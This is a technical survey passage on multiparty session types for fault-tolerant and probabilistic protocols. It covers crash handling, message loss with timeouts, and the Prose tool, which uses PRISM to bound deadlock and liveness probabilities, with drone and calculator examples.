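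The drawback is that global types can express fewer protocols. *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2023), for example, forbids a global type in which "crash" is the only label of a message. In the 2022 example, the backup server waits only for the main server to crash. To satisfy the rule, a designer would have to add an ordinary message from the main server to the backup.

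Hou and colleagues also built Teatrino, which generates Scala code from protocols with crash branches. They tested it on examples from research on session types and distributed systems, adding crash handling to each. They report that code generation took negligible time and that every potential crash had a handler.

These guarantees depend on accurate failure detection, meaning that a participant waiting for a crashed partner detects the crash and never treats a slow partner as crashed. The 2022 theory also assumes that channels deliver every message in order unless the recipient has crashed. Two programs on one computer can nearly meet these assumptions, since the operating system can report that a program has ended. But a planner that receives no reply over a radio link cannot determine whether the drone has crashed, the reply was lost or the flight is taking longer than usual.

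### Networks that lose messages

Le Brun and Dardha (2023), in *MAGπ*, built their theory around the fact that participants can detect a failure only through a timeout, which may also occur when nothing has failed. In their main example, one participant sends another a "ping" and waits for a reply. If none comes, it tries up to twice more. It then tells a third participant "ok" if it received a reply, or "ko" if it did not.

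One rule, which deletes a message in transit, represents most failures. Deleting every message from one participant has the same effect as a crash, and deleting every message between two participants represents a broken link. Several broken links split the network into parts. A message counts as delayed if the receiver times out while it is still in transit. Messages can also overtake each other.

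Reliability depends on the pair of participants. For example, two programs on the same machine may have a reliable connection to each other but an unreliable link to a distant third. Le Brun and Dardha proved that in a checked system, every receive that involves an unreliable sender has a timeout branch, and receives from only reliable senders have none. Like Barwell and colleagues, they work bottom-up. Properties such as deadlock-freedom are decidable if the message queues have a limited length.

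The result "ko" means only that three waits ended without a reply. If a planner treats it as proof of a crash, it may send a second drone while the first is still flying. The proofs guarantee that no participant gets stuck in its communication, although the first drone's answer may stay unread in the queue, but they don't prevent the two drones from being in the same place. A designer who relies on an accurate failure detector has no reason to plan for this situation, so the weaker assumptions are safer for drones.

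They also limit what the theory can guarantee. A timeout has no fixed length, so the types cannot express or check a deadline. Liveness covers only receivers, because a message that arrives too late may never be read.

*Fault-Tolerant Multiparty Session Types with Global Escape Loops* (2025) describes another way to handle lost messages. The receiver declares a default value in advance, and the program uses it if the communication fails. This lets the protocol continue, but somebody has to choose a safe default. For instance, when two drones are close together, an old position may be a poor substitute for a missing one.

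### Failures that remain outside

None of these theories handles clock deadlines, crashes and lost messages together. Affine timed sessions have deadlines but assume that notice of a cancellation always arrives. The crash-stop theories and the theory of Le Brun and Dardha have no clocks.

Some failures are missing from all of these models. Le Brun and Dardha list duplicated messages among the faults of real networks, but their rules never copy a message, so their model does not cover a faulty network that delivers a "release the parcel" command twice. Under the crash-stop assumption, a crashed participant never returns, which excludes a drone that restarts in mid-air with no memory of its task.

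Le Brun and Dardha also exclude Byzantine faults, in which a participant behaves arbitrarily. A hijacked drone might report one position to the planner and another to a nearby drone. Type checking does not prevent this, because the attacker's program is not the one that passed the check. A monitor does not help either if the false report has the right label and timing.

A drone can also send a false position because its satellite receiver is faulty. Like the "done" sent from inside the hangar, this message passes every check, so it triggers no timeout or crash branch.

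## Bounding the probability that a protocol gets stuck

Crash-stop types cannot express how likely a drone is to fail. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*, Junge, Lee and colleagues (2026) put probabilities into the types. From these they compute and prove a lower bound, such as 0.69, on the probability that the system avoids deadlock. Dalrymple wanted guarantees of this form for Safeguarded AI, although this one concerns deadlock rather than harm to people. Yoshida and Dave Parker are among the five authors, and the paper acknowledges two ARIA grants.

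The method is bottom-up. One tool infers a local type from each participant's program, and a second translates the resulting typing context into the input language of PRISM, which computes the bound.

### Programs that flip coins

The programs have one new instruction. `flip(p)` continues in one way with probability p and in another with probability 1 − p. Here is a drone that gets lost more often on long flights, which are the tasks numbered 100 and above:

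```
drone:  planner?(t).
        if t < 100 then flip(0.98) { planner ◁ done. 0 | nobody ◁ lost. 0 }
                   else flip(0.90) { planner ◁ done. 0 | nobody ◁ lost. 0 }
```

The system has no participant called "nobody". Communication is synchronous, so a drone that tries to send "lost" waits for ever, and the planner and the logger wait with it. The inferred local type is:

```
drone:  planner?⟨nat⟩;
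        Σ { ⊕ { 0.98: planner!done; end,   0.02: nobody!lost; end },
            ⊕ { 0.90: planner!done; end,   0.10: nobody!lost; end } }
```

Each ⊕ now gives a probability for every message, and Σ lists alternatives without probabilities. The type still includes the coin flips, but it represents the test `t < 100` as a nondeterministic choice because it records only that t is a natural number.

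This loss of information makes the analysis possible. Junge and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of untyped programs, whether a participant will ever receive a message it cannot handle. Their proof uses two participants to build a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can run any algorithm. One participant carries out the machine's instructions and the other stores its counters. When the machine halts, the first sends "stop", a label that the second cannot handle. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a message will arrive could also decide whether any given computation halts, which is impossible. Types contain no counter values, so the model is finite and type checking always ends.

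### Merging and subtyping

The two outcomes of a flip may have different types, and merging combines these types into one. If the program sends a different message in each outcome, as in the drone program, the merged type lists both messages with their probabilities. If both outcomes can lead to the same message, its probability in the merged type is the average of its probabilities in the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

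Suppose a server is equally likely to be healthy or degraded. A healthy server acknowledges a request with probability 0.9 and then sends "hi". A degraded one acknowledges it with probability 0.5 and then sends "lo":

```
healthy:   ⊕ { 0.9: ok, then hi;               0.1: error }
degraded:  ⊕ { 0.5: ok, then lo;               0.5: error }
merged:    ⊕ { 0.7: ok, then Σ { hi, lo };     0.3: error }
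```

The 0.7 is exact, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the probability of the later choice between "hi" and "lo" is lost, so the analysis has to allow for "hi" following any share of the acknowledgements, although the actual share is about 64 per cent (0.45 out of 0.70).

A finished program merges only with another finished program, so a random choice between answering and silently halting has no type. The lost drone therefore has to send a message to nobody.

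Engineers can also declare a local type in advance and check a program against it. As in the original theory, the program may leave out some alternatives when sending and accept extra labels when receiving. A program that passes has bounds at least as good as those of the declared type. However, the probabilities within an alternative must match exactly. If the type specifies that a drone gets lost on 2 per cent of flights, a program for a drone that gets lost on only 1 per cent fails the check, even though the lower rate is safer.

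### The worst fair scheduler

The typing context is a Markov decision process because it contains both random and nondeterministic choices. A state records how far each participant has got in the protocol. Sending a message can take three steps: a nondeterministic choice among the alternatives, a random choice of message, and the communication itself.

Only the random step has a probability, so a question such as "how likely is a deadlock?" has no single answer yet. A scheduler settles everything else, namely which participant acts next and which alternative it follows. Once the scheduler is fixed, the probability of any finite run is the product of the probabilities along it. Junge and colleagues define the two bounds over all fair schedulers:

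```
deadlock-freedom:  1 − (highest probability of reaching a deadlock)
liveness:          lowest probability of a run in which
                   nobody waits for ever
```

For the drone, the worst scheduler always picks the long flight, so both bounds are 0.90. If the planner sends only short tasks, the true probability is 0.98, but the types don't specify which tasks it sends.

Without the restriction to fair schedulers, the liveness bound would often be useless, because a scheduler could never schedule the logger's communications. Fairness also means that a participant with an internal choice eventually makes it, but it does not require the choice to vary. The scheduler may pick the same alternative every time, because a test such as `t < 100` may always have the same result.

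The paper's opening example shows how a bound arises in a loop. A worker drives a counter up or down and changes direction depending on its state. Changing to "down" causes a deadlock with probability 0.1, and changing to "up" ends the session properly with probability 0.2. The counter has no upper limit, so the program has infinitely many states, but its types give a small finite model.

In the worst case the worker keeps changing direction. Let d be the probability of an eventual deadlock just before a change to "down". Either the deadlock happens at once, or the change succeeds (0.9), the next change to "up" does not end the session (0.8), and the worker is back where it began:

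```
d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × d
d = 0.1 / 0.28 = 5/14
```

The session therefore avoids deadlock with probability at least 9/14, or about 0.64. Junge and colleagues prove in their main theorems that such a lower bound, derived from the types, also holds for the programs, whatever the data's actual values and whatever fair order the participants act in.

### A calculator that can fail

In another example, a user sends a number to a server, which passes it to a calculator. The calculator adds one and returns the result to the user, and the next round begins. If the number is 256 or more, the calculator sends an error to the server with probability 0.2, and the server asks again.

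The calculator could keep failing forever while the user waits, so the protocol is not live under the ordinary definition. But the probability of n errors in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Both bounds are therefore 1, and the protocol is "almost-surely" deadlock-free and live.

A second version of the calculator has worse faults. The 0.2 now consists of three parts:

- With probability 0.1, the calculator reports an ordinary error and the server may try again.
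- With probability 0.05, the error is critical. The calculator and the server both quit, and the user waits in vain.
- With probability 0.05, the connection fails. The server keeps retrying and may or may not reconnect.

Before each request, however, the server has a 0.1 chance of upgrading the calculator to a mode that never fails. PRISM gives bounds of 0.69 for deadlock-freedom and 0.526 for liveness. Both follow from equations like the previous one, where d is the highest probability of a deadlock and w the highest probability that somebody waits for ever:

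```
d = 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × d),   so d ≈ 0.310
w = 0.9 × (0.10 + 0.90 × w),   so w ≈ 0.474
```

The factor 0.9 is the chance that no upgrade happens. Endless retrying does not count as a deadlock, so the worst scheduler for d always reconnects, which exposes the system to another critical error. The worst scheduler for w never reconnects, so a failed connection also counts as a failure.

These bounds also assume that every number is 256 or more. In the researchers' program for this example, the user starts with 1, so nothing can go wrong in the first 255 rounds. The probability that no upgrade has happened by then is 0.9²⁵⁵, or about two in a trillion. The program therefore almost never fails, although the bound allows it to fail nearly half the time.

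Junge and colleagues show the same loss in a much smaller program. If `true` holds, the program sends a message its partner is waiting for. Otherwise it flips a fair coin to decide whether to send that message or get stuck. The second branch never runs, so the program is certainly live, but its bound is 0.5 because the types do not record the test's result. A high bound is therefore good evidence that a protocol works, but a low one may be due only to information the types leave out.

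### The tool Prose

The researchers implemented the translation and the analysis in a tool called Prose. It gives each participant its own module in the PRISM model, with one variable, here S, for the participant's position. For the original calculator, the module works like this:

```
receive a number:       S=0 → S=1
choose an alternative:  S=1 → S=2   or   S=1 → S=3
flip:                   S=3 → 0.8: S=4,  0.2: S=5
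send the result:        S=2 → S=0   or   S=4 → S=0
send an error:          S=5 → S=0
```

The sender's and receiver's modules take each communication step together, and an extra module blocks messages that only one side can handle. Junge and colleagues proved that every step of the typing context corresponds to exactly one step of the PRISM model, and vice versa.

PRISM can impose fairness only on all nondeterministic choices at once, which would wrongly force the results of a program's tests to vary. Prose therefore reformulates the deadlock and liveness checks so that PRISM can run them without a fairness condition. A run that ends in deadlock is finite, and every complete finite run counts as fair, so assuming fairness doesn't change the deadlock bound. For liveness, Prose first finds the states from which a fair scheduler can keep some participant waiting forever. PRISM then computes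 the highest probability of reaching one of them.

The team ran Prose on 12 protocols on a laptop. Eleven took between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds from program to result, and the remaining one took 1.3 seconds. Four of them show the range:

| Protocol | States | Time (seconds) | Deadlock-freedom bound | Liveness bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login through a third party | 19 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Faulty calculator | 43 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
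| Ten workers | 1,222 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Dining philosophers | 19,579 | 1.26 | 1 | 0 |

In the dining philosophers problem, neighbours at a round table share forks, and each needs two to eat. In this version, each philosopher picks at random which fork to reach for first. The system never deadlocks, but the liveness bound of 0 means that under some fair scheduler, at least one philosopher is certain to wait forever.

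This protocol has only three philosophers, three forks and one participant that registers meals, yet it is by far the largest model in the set. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of participants. Synchronous communication often limits this growth because participants must wait for each other. For example, of the more than a million combinations of positions for the ten workers, only 1,222 can occur. The benchmarks do not show whether the growth would be limited as much for a fleet of drones.

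Checking the programs directly would avoid the loss of precision, and the researchers tried this on a small system in which a chain of workers computes a factorial and each worker may fail. PRISM then has to track the value of every variable, and it ran out of memory at chain lengths of 14 and above. The researchers had left PRISM's memory limit at the default 1 gigabyte on a 16-gigabyte laptop, so 14 is not a firm limit, but the running time also rose much faster than it did when PRISM checked the types.

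The types make the analysis faster but less accurate. A worker fails with probability 0.3, or 0.5 if it receives a number of at least 100. The analysis has to assume 0.5 for every worker except the first, which receives no number. For ten workers, the true probability of success is about 0.7 per cent, while the analysis gives a lower bound of 0.14 per cent.

The proofs cover the translation as defined in the paper, not the code that implements it. The researchers used Claude Fable to help write Prose and GPT-6 Astra to help write the prototype that infers types. A bug in Prose or the prototype, like those in the 2019 robot verifier, could still make a bound wrong.

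### Other probabilistic session types

Yoshida worked on types for probabilistic programs long before the ARIA projects. *Probabilistic π-Calculus and Event Structures* (Varacca and Yoshida, 2007) adds random choices to the π-calculus, a mathematical model of communicating programs. It uses types to identify programs whose random behaviour stays well defined when the programs run in parallel. The results describe what such programs do but do not bound the probability of failure.

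Several later systems build on session types for two parties. *Probabilistic Analysis of Binary Sessions* (Inverso, Melgratti and colleagues, 2020) estimates how likely a session is to end successfully. Its theory gives every choice a probability, so it has no counterpart to Σ for a test whose outcome is unknown.

*Probabilistic Resource-Aware Session Types* (Das, Wang and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a language, NomosPro, that has both kinds of choice and can also bound the expected use of resources, such as the number of messages. Das and colleagues tested it on protocols that resend messages over a network that drops them with a fixed probability. *Probabilistic Refinement Session Types* (Fu, Das and Gaboardi, 2025) lets probabilities depend on variables, so one check can cover a family of protocols. The types of Junge and colleagues contain only fixed numbers and do not measure resource use.

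All three two-party systems, however, require programs to be completely free of deadlock. They cannot type a program that deadlocks once in a million runs, so they cannot measure its risk. NomosPro, whose `flip` inspired the one described here, and its successor also require the two outcomes of a flip to continue identically after the same message, so they would reject the server that sends "hi" or "lo".

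Aman and Ciobanu (2019), in *Probabilities in Session Types*, take a top-down approach to protocols among many participants. They attach probabilities to the choices in a global type and check that programs respect them. In this line of work, a probability can also be an interval, such as 0.1 to 0.2, which is useful when a designer has only a rough estimate. Aman and Ciobanu derive no bound on deadlock or liveness.

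*Compositional Interface Refinement Through Subtyping in Probabilistic Session Types* (Blechschmidt, Peters and Nestmann, 2025) lets several participants replace one. In its example, a court finds a defendant guilty in 35 per cent of cases. A designer can split the court into a judge and a defendant. The defendant offers a weak defence half the time, and the judge convicts in 70 per cent of those cases, which gives the same 35 per cent. This would help an engineer who first describes a drone as one unit and later separates its navigation from its camera. The theory guarantees complete deadlock-freedom. In the master's thesis behind the paper, Blechschmidt proposed deadlock-freedom with a bounded probability as a next step.

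Marco Carbone and Adele Veschetti had already used PRISM in this field in 2024, when they translated a probabilistic protocol language into it and compared the results with existing case studies. Their language describes both ends of each communication together and rules out deadlocks by design.

### Assumptions behind the bounds

Every probability comes from the person who writes the program or the type. The 0.98 in the drone example is a claim about batteries, weather and navigation, and neither the type checker nor PRISM can test it. A designer who is unsure can list 0.98 and 0.90 as alternatives in the type, and the bound then holds for the worse of the two. But because subtyping compares probabilities exactly, a drone with a true value of 0.95 fails the check against that type.

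The random choices in the model are also independent. If two drones each get lost with probability 0.1, the model gives a probability of 0.01 that both are lost. The true probability may be higher, because a storm could bring down both at once. To cover this, the designer has to model the storm, for example as another participant whose messages affect both drones.

The theory covers only synchronous communication among a fixed set of participants. Drones that communicate by radio need message queues, and a replacement drone would have to join mid-mission. Junge and colleagues leave both extensions to future work. Adding queues is likely to be difficult, since they make bottom-up checking undecidable even without probabilities.

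They also plan to add real time, using PRISM's support for models with clocks. Until then, a liveness bound of 1 does not limit delay. The original calculator eventually answers with probability 1, but its types cannot express the probability that it answers within ten seconds.
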